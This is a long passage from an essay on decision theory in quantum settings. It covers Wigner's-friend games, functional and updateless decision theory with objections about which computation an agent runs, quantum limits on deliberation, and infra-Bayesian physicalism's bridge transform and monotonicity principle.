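The Born rule is the less worrying of the two assumptions when the payoffs arrive outside. Suppose the spin has a 36% chance of "up" and a 64% chance of "down", and Wigner tests for the matching superposition. If the friend always sends the record, the Born rule gives "+" a probability of 0.36² + 0.64², or about 54%. Giving the two results equal weight would yield 50%. Anyone outside can repeat the game to see which figure is right. Freya can't use such a test to learn how much to care about the copy in the blue room, nor can a believer in many worlds use one to learn how much to care about people in other branches. Those weights must come from outside UDT, unless a more complete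 theory such as infra-Bayesian physicalism can replace them.

Unitary evolution of a person is a bigger assumption. If measurements cause a physical collapse, the blank note earns only $5 on average, while always sending the record still earns $7. If q is the friend's prior probability that her laboratory evolves unitarily, a blank note is worth $5 + $5 × q, so in a single round she should send one only if q is above 40%.

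If she plays many rounds, she should be much more willing to try it. Suppose there are 100 rounds, each with a fresh spin and a reset laboratory, and Wigner posts the results where she can see them. One policy is to send blanks until the first "−" and records from then on. Under unitary evolution, "−" never occurs, and she earns $300 more than she would by always sending the record. If collapse is physical, the first "−" comes after two rounds on average, and the policy costs her about $4. The policy is worth following if q is above roughly 1.3%, so a friend who is certain of the collapse rule would not try it.

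Nobody can play this game with a human friend, though, and perhaps nobody ever will. In the simplest version of the measurement that Polychronakos considers, the apparatus has to turn an observer who saw "up" into one who saw "down", and vice versa, by acting on all their particles in a coordinated way. Polychronakos thinks even a reasonable approximation would probably take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Steane questions whether one can treat a laboratory as an isolated system while measurements happen inside it. If not, the friend's result would already have leaked out, so a blank note would not protect anything.

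Small programs can already play a related game. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, built three simple agents as reversible circuits and ran them on an IBM quantum processor. One switches a device on or off according to what it observes, and another uses a first observation to guess a second. The third uses its first observation to decide how much money from a separate "wallet" to bet on a later one. Its betting rule is almost literally a policy chosen in advance, because the experimenters worked it out beforehand from the Born rule and the circuit carries it out without calculating any probabilities.

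In each run, an outside party either reads the agent's record or reverses the agent's measurement and measures the particle directly. Laux and Cavalcanti then score the resulting correlations. The score can be at most 0 if Local Friendliness (the three assumptions of Bong and colleagues) holds, and at most about 0.83 under quantum mechanics. All the agents scored above 0 on the real hardware, though errors in reading an agent's record would raise the Local Friendliness limit somewhat.

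These results support unitary evolution for agents that store an observation and act on it. Laux and Cavalcanti don't regard these agents as equivalent to human observers, and leave open the possibility that new physics could appear as the agents become more sophisticated. If new physics made the friend's state collapse, she should write down what she saw and take the $2.

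## Which physical processes carry out the agent's decision?

Laux and Cavalcanti designed their circuits, so they know which function each one computes. Other agents have to find this out. An agent that follows UDT or FDT needs to know which function it computes and what else in the world computes that function, because the value of an output depends on every place where it occurs.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a prisoner's dilemma in which the best choice depends on which physical processes carry out the agent's decision. Police have arrested a woman called Twinky and her clone, and neither cares what happens to the other. If both stay silent, each goes to prison for 1 year. If both confess, each gets 5 years. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years.

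Suppose Twinky follows FDT. If the clone is computing the same function on the same input, Twinky will serve 1 year if she stays silent and 5 if she confesses, so she should stay silent. If the clone is computing something else, Twinky's choice has no bearing on the clone's. Confessing then shortens her sentence by 1 year if the clone stays silent and by 5 years if the clone confesses.

### Two calculators

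MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued that there may be no fact about which of these cases Twinky is in. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't, so its display for 2 + 2 is "–4". If "–" has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then displays the negative of the answer, which is a different function. If people there write "–" in front of positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm each physical process runs, because that depends on how somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

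In Newcomb's problem, whether the predictor's simulation of you ran your algorithm also depends on how the simulation is interpreted. FDT recommends taking one box if it ran your algorithm and both if it ran a different one.

Philosophical definitions of physical computation usually require a mapping from physical states to computational states, but a great many such mappings exist. MacAskill points out that part of the US economy might happen to match the structure of FDT's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different, even though the economy is irrelevant to the choice.

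MacAskill also objects that most predictors don't run anything like your algorithm. A predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the intuition in favor of taking one doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method.

There is also no sharp line between a correlation and a prediction. Suppose a brain lesion makes people take one box and also, by some physical route, causes the money to be in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that someone checks for the lesion and puts the money in if they find it. If we gradually make this go-between more sophisticated, FDT's advice must switch to taking one box at some point, so a tiny physical change in the go-between changes what FDT recommends.

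Schwarz worries about how much Twinky must suppose. When she supposes that FDT's output is "confess", she supposes that everyone who ever follows FDT in this situation confesses. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that one event at one time went differently, but Schwarz knows of no good model for suppositions without limits in space and time, even when they are logically possible. He also worries that FDT's answers to other problems might change too. FDT could then recommend an act here because a different act would have good results in one of those problems.

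### Matching where it matters

One way to answer MacAskill is to stop asking whether two algorithms are the same and look for a match that the agent can use. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) takes this approach. Let f be the agent's function and g the function of some other process. They match if there is a reversible relabeling of inputs, α, and a reversible relabeling of outputs, β, such that

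g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x that matters to the decision. For the calculators, α leaves the inputs alone and β flips the sign. Anyone who knows what one calculator displays can work out what the other displays, whatever the foreigners mean by "–".

This deals with the sign convention. In Newcomb's problem, the money depends on the simulation's physical output, not on how anyone interprets it. If the simulation prints "une boîte" whenever you would say "one box", and the predictor fills the box in response, reinterpreting the French doesn't change how much money is in the box. Even a clone that always did the opposite of what Twinky does would match her, with β swapping the two answers. Twinky should then confess, since the clone will stay silent and she will go free.

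The match can also be partial. Suppose the clone has a worse memory than Twinky and different tastes in music. If these differences don't affect whether the clone confesses, Twinky can ignore them and stay silent. Game theorists have studied a similar problem using programs that read each other's code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model, the two programs cooperated only if their code was identical. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues built agents that can cooperate even when their code differs.

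However, a match for a single decision is easy to find. Twinky will either stay silent or confess, and tomorrow will be either wet or dry. If we pair silence with rain, the pairing may well hold, but her silence won't make it rain. Unlike the weather, the clone would still match her if the inputs were different. *Pragmatic FDT* therefore recommends testing both processes on many inputs and looking hard for one where they diverge. It also recommends randomized trials, to check that a predictor tracks people's decisions and not a gene correlated with them. The US economy is no longer a problem, because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could exploit.

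This is sensible advice, but it replaces MacAskill's question with an easier one. Tests can show that the clone has matched Twinky on every question so far, but not directly what it would have done today if Twinky had answered differently.

If the predictor goes by nationality alone, *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change where you come from. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski suggests that your choice and the prediction could still be weakly connected. For example, a Scot might take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. Supposing that this Scot takes one box may then mean supposing that the other readers do too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction.

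### Not knowing which function one computes

An agent that is unsure of a match can assign it a probability. In *Pragmatic FDT*, the agent starts with the act that a causal decision theorist would choose, and departs from it only if some match, weighted by its probability, offers more.

Let p be Twinky's probability that the clone's answer matches hers. If it doesn't depend on hers, she expects the clone to confess, as a causal theorist would. Confessing then costs her 5 years in either case. Silence costs her

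p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 9p

years on average, so she should stay silent if p is above 5/9, or about 56%. An imperfect copy needs no special treatment, since it just has a lower p.

Weighting also makes the jump in FDT's advice less troubling. Let p now be the probability that the prediction in Newcomb's problem follows your choice. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than taking both, so the advice flips when p is 0.1%, where the two options are worth the same. The jump is only worrying if p goes from 0 to 1 when the go-between becomes slightly more sophisticated, as it would under a strict test of whether two algorithms are identical.

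Kocurek points out that most people don't know which function they compute, so this kind of uncertainty is realistic. But if, as MacAskill argues, there is no fact about which function Twinky's brain computes, she can't be uncertain about it. She can still be uncertain whether the clone will stay silent if she does, which is enough for the calculation. Relying on that uncertainty also makes her reasoning look more like an evidential theorist's, unless the tests for a match can exclude correlations like the one between Fred's gene and his smoking.

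Demski accepts that the objection is a big challenge for FDT, but notes that people who use subjective probabilities already accept that the world doesn't dictate the probabilities in a decision problem. Logical counterfactuals might be subjective in the same way. Demski also thinks that we need facts about computation for other purposes, such as deciding whether an organism is suffering. This second argument relies on a disputed theory of mind, and even if we need such facts, they may not exist.

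### Can the agent draw the boundary itself?

Perhaps the agent decides which processes count as itself, based on what it cares about. UDT's utility function ranks complete histories of the world, which don't specify which part of the world is "me". A commenter on MacAskill's post concludes that UDT forces agents to be altruistic toward their copies. Someone who cares only about whoever is having this very thought can't express that preference in a ranking of histories.

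Another commenter suggests that a person already facing the bomb could get around this by adopting a utility function that counts only the copies that failed to commit themselves in advance and then saw the bomb. Under UDT, the person should then take the safe box. The first commenter replies that this person would still be selfish, but in a different and perhaps alien way.

An imperfect copy makes it harder to avoid such choices. If the clone has lost half of Twinky's memories, physics won't determine whether Twinky should care about the clone as she cares about herself. Sometimes her answer makes the question about functions unnecessary. Schwarz points out that if she cared equally about both prison sentences, silence would be the dominant option, sometimes better than confessing and never worse. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence reduces the total from 10 years to 2, and if the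 clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. A causal theorist with these values would also stay silent.

But Twinky's values don't determine what the clone will do. In the original story she doesn't care about the clone, but followers of FDT still want to know whether its answer will match hers, because her own sentence depends on it. The same question arises with Newcomb's predictor, even if nobody cares what happens to the simulation.

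### Inspecting oneself

An agent that can measure itself has better evidence about its copies. If Twinky and the clone are programs, Twinky can compare their code, find the one line that differs, and check whether it affects this decision. This might raise p from 60% to nearly 100% or lower it to 0%. An agent can also learn from experience. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might easily infer that it controls both players. It could have more trouble working out that they run on separate computers and don't influence each other.

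Inspection doesn't settle which function the agent computes in MacAskill's sense, because inspection is another physical process whose result someone has to interpret. Suppose the foreign calculator tests itself by checking its answer for 3 × 3 against one stored at the factory. Both are "–9", so it passes. The ordinary calculator compares 9 with 9 and also passes. Neither test shows what "–" means. An agent that reads its own memory has the same problem, because it interprets the report using the same conventions in which the report was written. The agent can still learn how some of its states depend on others, which is what it needs to compare itself with a copy.

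Self-inspection can also break the match between Twinky and the clone, because if only Twinky inspects herself, they may no longer be responding to the same input. *Pragmatic FDT* describes an agent that can reliably detect whether it is in Newcomb's simulation. Its best policy is to take one box in the simulation and both in reality, which earns it $1,001,000. To prevent this, the predictor has to make the simulated inspection give the same result as the real one.

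### Why deliberation needs something classical

The argument so far has assumed that an agent's state can be copied, which isn't true of quantum states in general. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that a purely quantum system couldn't be an agent. On their account, an agent must build a model of its world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus has to model the same morning once with each choice, and so needs two copies of the model.

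The no-cloning theorem implies that no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine copies both |up⟩ and |down⟩ onto a blank spin. Linearity then determines what it does to a superposition:

(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩)|blank⟩ → a|up⟩|up⟩ + b|down⟩|down⟩

Two real copies would be in the state

(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩)(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩)

which also contains terms with one spin up and the other down. The two expressions agree only if a or b is zero. Copying works perfectly when one knows in advance that the state belongs to a particular set of perfectly distinguishable states, such as |up⟩ and |down⟩. Physicists call a complete set of this kind a basis.

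Adlam and colleagues consider a "purely quantum" agent, which evolves unitarily and has no preferred basis. It can't copy the unknown states it encounters. It could move one into its memory, but that would remove the state from the environment, so modeling it would be pointless unless other systems were in a similar state. Imperfect copies don't help much. When the best possible machine makes two copies, each passes a test for the original state 5/6 of the time. This rate falls toward 2/3 as the number of copies grows, compared with 1/2 for a state picked at random.

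Even an unlimited supply of identical states would not let an agent always choose the better action by testing its options first. Suppose an agent wants a spin to be up, and can either leave it alone or flip it. It tries both actions on spare spins in the same state and uses the results to control what it does to a third. If it knows that the spins are always either |up⟩ or |down⟩, this works every time. But suppose the spins are in a superposition that gives "up" 75% of the time when left alone. The circuit that Adlam and colleagues tested gives "up" only 62.5% of the time, because the trials don't clearly show which action is better and the agent applies a mixture of the two. They prove that no quantum operation can always choose the better action in this way when the state is unknown.

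Agents therefore need a classical resource, namely a known basis in which they can copy information. Decoherence normally provides one, either because the surroundings constantly monitor a system or because a large system effectively decoheres itself. So Adlam and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out ordinary agents in a many-worlds universe, or a human friend in a sealed laboratory that evolves unitarily as a whole. A program on a quantum computer could also deliberate if its observations reach it in a basis it can use.

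UDT doesn't avoid the problem just because an agent can work out a policy beforehand and then only has to look up its response. Adlam and colleagues agree that a single calculation doesn't require copying, but think a table covering every situation would be impractical in a complex environment. The table would also need a known basis. A physical process can't reliably respond differently to states it can't reliably tell apart, and two different superpositions of up and down usually can't be told apart with certainty.

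Decoherence partly answers MacAskill's objection. It picks out some physical states as suitable for storing symbols, because an agent can copy them and consult them repeatedly, but it doesn't determine which of those states means "yes" and which means "no".

### Can there be exact copies and predictors?

The standard examples of UDT and FDT use exact copies and very reliable predictors. If an agent's decision depended on an unknown quantum state inside it, nobody could copy the agent exactly. But if Adlam and colleagues are right, the information an agent deliberates with has to be copyable. A predictor can in principle copy this information without duplicating every particle in the agent's body. So their argument supports the standard examples, at least for agents that choose by deliberating.

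If the agent leaves its choice to a quantum measurement, even a perfect copy may choose differently. Suppose Twinky measures a spin that is equally likely to come out up or down, and lets the result decide whether she confesses. A clone that does the same with an identically prepared spin will match her only half the time. A predictor who knows only the spin's state can't do better than chance.

Most of the examples don't need perfect prediction, however. If Newcomb's predictor is equally accurate for both choices, an agent following FDT should take one box whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%, provided the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure.

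### Should decision theorists state their metaphysics?

The blogger Elias Schmied (2026), in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, argues that defenders of FDT can't justify it without controversial claims about what exists. Suppose someone has just created an AI, and Omega immediately threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless it pays $100. Making the threat is slightly costly, and Omega wouldn't have made it without predicting that the AI would pay. The AI has had no time to commit itself to refusing. Schmied sees three ways to make sense of refusing now:

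- Other branches of reality exist, and refusing prevents blackmail in them.
- Refusing changes the past, or makes the present situation impossible.
- The AI might be the abstract computation that determines whether Omega makes the threat.

Schmied finds claims like these plausible but says that most people don't accept them, and criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for leaving them out. Schmied quotes Scott Garrabrant's remark that FDT's central idea is that "I am an algorithm" and not a physical object. This idea makes MacAskill's calculators a more serious problem, because someone who identifies with their algorithm needs there to be a fact about which algorithm that is.

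One could instead say that the AI cares about other branches without believing they are real. Schmied calls this a formal trick, because nobody cares about something they don't regard as real on some level. That may be true of people, but an engineer can build a machine that weighs outcomes by its original probabilities and refuses to pay, without giving it any beliefs about other branches. This explains why the machine refuses, but it doesn't give a blackmailed person who doesn't share the machine's values a reason to refuse.

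Wei Dai replied in the comments on Schmied's post that the original account of UDT explicitly assumed that the decision maker is a program and that all mathematical structures may exist. Dai agrees that the presentation of FDT played down these assumptions, and knows of no strong argument for preferring FDT to UDT. Dai thinks FDT became more prominent mainly because it appeared in an academic paper and Yudkowsky preferred it.

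Dai adds that openness about metaphysics doesn't solve everything. If all possible worlds exist, it makes sense for an agent to keep giving some weight to worlds that don't match its observations. But the idea that impossible worlds exist too seems to make no sense, so it is unclear what an agent is reasoning about when it supposes that its function gives an output it doesn't give.

Even if Dai's assumptions are right, an agent made of matter still has to translate a physical description of the world into a description of the programs it runs. Dai listed this translation as an open problem in 2009, and MacAskill objects that there may be too many ways to do it. The bridge transform is an attempt to make the translation precise. It turns beliefs about physics and computations into beliefs about which computations the physical world carries out.

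## Is there a formal theory of an updateless agent inside a quantum system?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the framework the bridge transform belongs to, is the most direct attempt at such a theory so far. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel, and their *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) sets out its definitions. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies them to an agent whose memory evolves unitarily along with everything around it. This agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT, but represents its beliefs differently from Dai's agent and is more restricted in what it can care about.

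### Looking for oneself in the world

Most formal learners, like the video-game player Alexei, predict their own observations. Kosoy thinks this gives them strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. If the robot describes the world in pixels, the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes, is only slightly more complicated than the hypothesis that physics always works as usual, so the robot would take it seriously. In the language of physics, that hypothesis is very contrived, because a camera is a complicated object of no fundamental importance.

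Kosoy's agent starts with hypotheses about the physical world that don't mention the agent. It then searches each hypothetical world for places where its own source code is running. Any input the code is running on is one the agent could find itself observing. This gives a way to link physical events to inputs, which UDT and FDT don't provide.

To carry out the search, the agent needs joint beliefs about the physical state of the world, φ, and a list γ of what every program outputs. The state φ can cover the world's whole history. Kosoy and Appel call γ a computational universe. Most such lists give the wrong output for some programs, but an agent that hasn't run every program can't tell which list is correct. The agent's own code is one of the programs, so γ also determines its policy.

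### Choosing by the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary expected utility maximizer has only one, and it doesn't consider any of them more likely than another. Economists call this lack of definite probabilities Knightian uncertainty. The agent calculates each policy's expected loss (utility with its sign reversed) under every distribution in the set, then chooses the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest.

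The theory uses sets because an embedded agent is smaller than its world, so the truth may not match any hypothesis it can hold in full. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) discusses an agent that sees one bit a day. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern it could learn, and it has no idea what governs the odd ones. Suppose it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses when two thirds of them are zeros. Kosoy points out that ordinary updating may then fail to find the pattern in the even bits, because a hypothesis that is wrong about them can gain more probability by fitting the odd bits better. If the agent instead allows for every way the odd bits might behave, its expected loss is guaranteed to be no higher than the worst case it planned for, as long as the truth is somewhere in its set.

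To evaluate a policy, the agent counts only the probability of computational universes in which its code follows that policy, and it doesn't scale that probability back up to 1. If the agent has a single probability distribution, policies it is unlikely to follow therefore get low expected losses. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1 and the agent is 99% sure that it won't follow a certain policy. That policy's expected loss can't exceed 0.01. If the agent were certain not to follow it, the expected loss would be zero, the lowest possible.

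Kosoy solves this by making the agent completely uncertain about its own policy. For every policy, the agent's set of probability distributions includes one that gives that policy probability 1, so the agent can compare all policies fairly. Levi and Spohn held that a deliberating agent shouldn't assign probabilities to its options, and Kosoy's solution makes this a technical requirement. This uncertainty also removes the division by zero that arises when an agent knows it won't take the $5.

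The agent resembles a UDT agent because it compares whole policies and evaluates each one by supposing that its own program gives the outputs the policy prescribes. Anything in the world that depends on those outputs, such as a predictor's forecast, changes with them. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) describes these agents as using functional decision theory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism still needs logical counterfactuals, but they are part of the agent's joint beliefs about programs and physics.

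Kosoy and Appel depart from UDT in one respect. An agent that follows UDT is responsible for its output on every input, including what a copy of it with false memories would do. They argue that a learner has to trust its own memory, so their agent is responsible only for what it does in histories it has really lived through. They tentatively define a remembered history as real if the physical world carried out the agent's decision at each earlier stage. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* mostly uses a simpler definition that is closer to UDT, but its theorems hold under both.

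### When does the world carry out a program?

The bridge transform is meant to determine which programs a physical world runs, based on the idea that a world runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output.

Let α be the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives the same output for a program, the world carries out that program. If their outputs differ, the physical facts don't determine the program's output, so the world doesn't carry it out, or does so only partly.

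The bridge transform starts with the agent's beliefs about pairs (γ, φ) and returns beliefs about triples (γ, α, φ). It allows a distribution over triples if the distribution passes two tests:

1. The true computational universe γ is always a member of α.
2. Choose any rule s that replaces each γ with some computational universe s(γ). Apply it throughout the distribution, discard the probability of every triple in which s(γ) isn't in α, and then ignore α. The result must be one of the beliefs the agent started with.

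The second test reflects the idea that if physics leaves a program's output open, one can change that output without changing the physics. Discarding probability can leave distributions that total less than 1, so the sets include these too.

The smallest interesting case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1. As an illustration, suppose the only physical fact is whether a lamp is on, and the agent has these beliefs:

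| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 1 | 90% | 10% |
| If the program outputs 0 | 20% | 80% |
| Smaller of the two | 20% | 10% |

The agent has no probabilities for the output itself. If the world doesn't carry out the program, α contains both outputs. Let s replace every output with 0. By the second test, the probability that the lamp is on and the program isn't carried out is at most 20%. If s instead replaces every output with 1, the probability that the lamp is off and the program isn't carried out is at most 10%. The total probability that the program isn't carried out is therefore at most 30%.

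Kosoy and Appel prove the general formula. The highest probability that the world doesn't carry out the program is

1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between the two rows, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Here d is 0.7. If the lamp always showed the output, d would be 1 and the world would certainly carry out the program. If the lamp ignored the output, d would be 0 and the program might not run anywhere.

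The bridge transform can establish that a world runs a program, but it can never rule this out, because a closer look might reveal some small detail that depends on the program's output. This asymmetry later causes a problem for the agent's values.

MacAskill's two calculators don't pose a problem for this definition. Both displays depend on what 2 + 2 is, so a world containing either one carries out that sum, whatever the minus sign means. But the definition relies on beliefs about how physics would differ if a program's output differed, which may vary between agents. An agent already certain of the output also has to count the program as running, so the answer to whether the universe is running "2 + 2" is always yes, as Kosoy says in a comment on the 2021 post.

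Kosoy and Appel consider whether this makes computation subjective. They note that an agent's knowledge is physical, so if an agent in the world has learned a fact, the state of the world depends on that fact, and anyone who knows how the agent reasons should agree. They only sketch this answer and say that a formal theory has yet to be built.

### A memory tape in a quantum world

The agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* consists of a policy and a memory tape. At each step, an interaction writes an observation of the environment on the tape. The policy then selects an action based on the whole record, the tape records the action, and the environment undergoes the corresponding unitary change. The tape and environment together evolve unitarily, so no observation causes a collapse.

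The physical facts in the model are the results of every possible measurement on the tape and environment together, including tests for superpositions such as |plus⟩. For a given policy, the Born rule gives the probabilities for each measurement separately. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for incompatible measurements, such as reading the friend's memory and testing her laboratory for |plus⟩. The model therefore assumes nothing about how the results of different measurements are correlated, and the agent's set includes every joint distribution consistent with these separate probabilities.

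The model includes only the programs that give the agent's response to each possible record. The agent is completely uncertain about its policy, and the bridge transform then determines which of these responses the world carries out. If the world carries out the response to a record, it contains an instance of the agent that has made the observations in that record.

The results do not exactly match the collapse rule. If "up" has a 50% chance, the chance that no instance sees "up" need not be 50%, and one instance can see "up" while another sees "down".

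The counterexamples use a single observation of a spin that is equally likely to come out up or down. After it, the agent does A or B, which affects only what the tape records. Suppose its policy is to do A in both cases. The tape and spin are then in the state

(|up⟩|saw "up", did A⟩ + |down⟩|saw "down", did A⟩)/√2

If we test for exactly this state, a policy that differs in one response passes with probability (1/2)² = 1/4, because the state it leads to shares only one of the two terms.

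| After "up" | After "down" | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | B | 1/4 |
| B | A | 1/4 |
| B | B | 0 |

The actual policy always passes. As with the lamp, the physical facts can leave another policy open only to the extent that it could have produced the same result. The probabilities for the other three policies add up to 1/4 + 1/4 + 0 = 1/2. So with a probability of at least 1/2, the facts settle the agent's responses to both "up" and "down". In that case, the world contains two instances of the agent that have seen different results.

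The same table disproves the other idea. The facts can leave the response to "up" open only if they allow one of the two policies that do B after "up", and those two add up to 1/4. The chance that no instance sees "up" is therefore at most 25%, whereas the collapse rule gives 50%. According to *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics*, the exact maximum is as low as the theory's general bounds permit, about 13%. Both ideas may become true as the number of available actions grows, but nobody has proved this.

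### How far the Born rule survives

Although the exact match fails, an approximate one holds. Let p be the probability that the collapse rule gives to some set of complete histories. Theorem 4.19 limits how likely it can be that no instance of the agent lives through any of them:

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ highest probability of no instance ≤ 1 − p

Subtracting from 1 gives the lowest probability that there is such an instance, which is easier to compare with p.

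| Probability by the collapse rule | Lowest probability of an instance is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 87% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.995% |

The match is close for extremely unlikely and very likely events and loose in between, which is enough for statistics over long runs. If an agent measures many spins, the collapse rule gives a tiny probability to records with frequencies far from those it predicts, so probably no instance of the agent has such a record. Kosoy comments that under decoherence, every instance's statistical tests will converge on the collapse rule's probabilities.

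Like the many-worlds view, the theory therefore allows several instances to coexist, but it doesn't imply that every branch contains one. An instance can even be more certain to reach some intermediate record than to reach any of that record's possible continuations. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* loosely describes this as branches "disappearing" and leaves open what this means.

The model assumes the Born rule, so these results don't explain where quantum probabilities come from. They show that one can assume the rule for each measurement, leave out collapse and joint probabilities, and still recover roughly what the collapse rule predicts for an agent's records.

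### Do the two accounts recommend the same policies?

Suppose the agent's loss is 0 if it sees "up" and 1 if it sees "down". Under the collapse rule, the expected loss is 1/2. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for a selfish agent counts only its best-off instance, so the loss is 1 only if no instance sees "up". The worst-case expected loss is about 0.13.

Repeating the observation doesn't necessarily make the two figures converge. If none of the agent's actions changes the spin, every later observation gives the same result as the first. After N steps, the collapse rule gives an expected total loss of N/2, while the infra-Bayesian figure is about 0.13 × N.

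Theorem 4.26 gives a condition under which the best achievable losses do agree in the long run. In the theorem, the agent's situation is a network of states, and each observation result leaves the environment in one known state. From any state, some policy must have a nonzero chance of reaching any other. This holds, for example, if the agent can rotate the spin before looking again, because it can then reverse a bad first result.

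The proof has two parts. First, any policy's infra-Bayesian loss is at most its loss under the collapse rule. Second, when the condition holds, any policy's infra-Bayesian loss is at least the lowest loss achievable under the collapse rule, minus an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. The difference per step therefore shrinks to zero for the best policies. A bad policy can still get stuck after its first few observations and have very different infra-Bayesian and collapse-rule losses.

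If the condition fails, the network splits into parts that the agent can't leave. The two accounts weigh these parts differently, with the infra-Bayesian agent giving more weight to the lucky ones. But the best long-run policies still agree, because the first observation determines which part the agent is in and the agent can't change that. An ordinary agent facing repeated, reversible choices can therefore rely on either account.

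### Measuring the agent

The model can describe an agent that someone measures from outside. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* adds Wigner as a third system alongside the spin and the friend. It also extends Baumann and Brukner's protocol so that the friend chooses an action after her observation. If her policy is to always take the same action, it is certain that an instance of Wigner sees "+".

The friend then faces a loss that depends only on Wigner's result. If she applies the collapse rule to her laboratory, she picks a constant policy that is not the best one under unitary evolution, whereas an infra-Bayesian friend picks the best one. As in the game with the note, much of this advantage comes from assuming unitary evolution.

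Kosoy says that different agents' expectations should be consistent even when decoherence fails, but concedes that this claim isn't fully formalized. The Wigner's friend example supports the claim, though the post omits the detailed calculations.

The model is much less suited to an agent that measures itself. The agent makes the same measurement of the environment at every step, and its tape isn't part of the environment. The policy reads the tape perfectly, but only to see which symbols are on it. The agent could use its actions to copy its record into the environment and then observe the copy, which resembles a phone reading its battery. But it can't test whether its own record and the spin are in a superposition, as Albert's automaton does with its second register. One could treat the first register as part of the environment, but the agent's policy would then no longer respond to it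 directly.

Drawing a line between agent and environment also goes against the purpose of the theory, as *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics* acknowledges. In a full version, the agent would find itself in a description of physics that didn't single it out. It would also need what the post calls a "theory of origin", an account of how a world with those physical laws came to contain something that runs the agent's code. Nobody has formalized this. The toy model instead includes the agent's policy in the laws of motion.

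Other simplifications matter less. The sets of actions and observations are finite, and so is the number of steps, though according to the post a finite time limit is probably not essential. Policies are deterministic, but an agent can still randomize by measuring a quantum coin in its environment.

### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

In worst-case choice, the agent acts as if an adversary picked the least favorable distribution in its set. Kosoy uses this image in the interview with Filan only to explain the calculation, and the agent doesn't have to believe that the world is hostile. If it averaged over the set instead, it would have a single distribution again and lose the guarantee that motivated the sets.

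The friend's choice between sending a record and sending a blank note shows a drawback of the guarantee. Always sending the record earns the same whether or not her laboratory evolves unitarily, while a blank note earns more if it does and less if a physical collapse occurs. If her set includes both possibilities, she judges the blank note by the collapse case and sends the record. She also won't try blank notes for even a few rounds, because she would earn slightly less if collapse is real, and she gives no weight to the much larger possible gain.

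She doesn't have to treat this question as Knightian. Kosoy and Appel let an agent assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses and use sets only within each one. If she gives unitary evolution a high enough probability, she sends the blank note. It is hard to decide which uncertainties should get a probability. An agent that plans for the worst case on too many of them will pass up good bets, but doing so on too few will leave it with fewer guarantees.

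### An agent that can't wish for less

Kosoy regards a different problem as the strongest objection to the 2021 theory. The theory's agents must obey the monotonicity principle, which requires that the loss never goes up when the world carries out more programs. For an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room, having neither experience must be the worst outcome and having both must be the best, however unpleasant the rooms are.

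The principle follows because the bridge transform is one-sided, in that it can never rule out that a program is running. If an agent would hate a certain program to run, its worst case already includes that program running. Preventing the program from running in one place doesn't improve the worst case, so the agent's aversion has no effect on its choices.

As a consequence, death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. For an agent with broader concerns, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world full of suffering does no harm. These conclusions are hard to accept because people can easily imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing.

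The rule of counting only the best-off copy also leads to a strange choice for Freya, who will wake up in both a blue room and a green one. If an unpleasant noise plays in one of the rooms, a selfish Freya who follows this rule won't pay to stop it, because her other copy will be comfortable. UDT allows her to weigh the copies in any way she likes.

The rule also causes difficulties with predictors. Kosoy and Appel's proof that their agent's losses match the standard ones covers only environments that react solely to what the agent actually does, not to what it *would* do. If Omega predicts a selfish agent by simulating it, the simulation is another instance, and its experiences count in the agent's loss even if the events it experiences never happen outside the simulation. Kosoy and Appel think a less selfish loss function could avoid this.

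They offer four possible responses to the monotonicity principle, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Perfect physicalists must obey it, but people aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. Describing people would then take a theory of agents who treat their own point of view as special.
- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to great suffering may be giving some weight to an afterlife that is better than the worst case.
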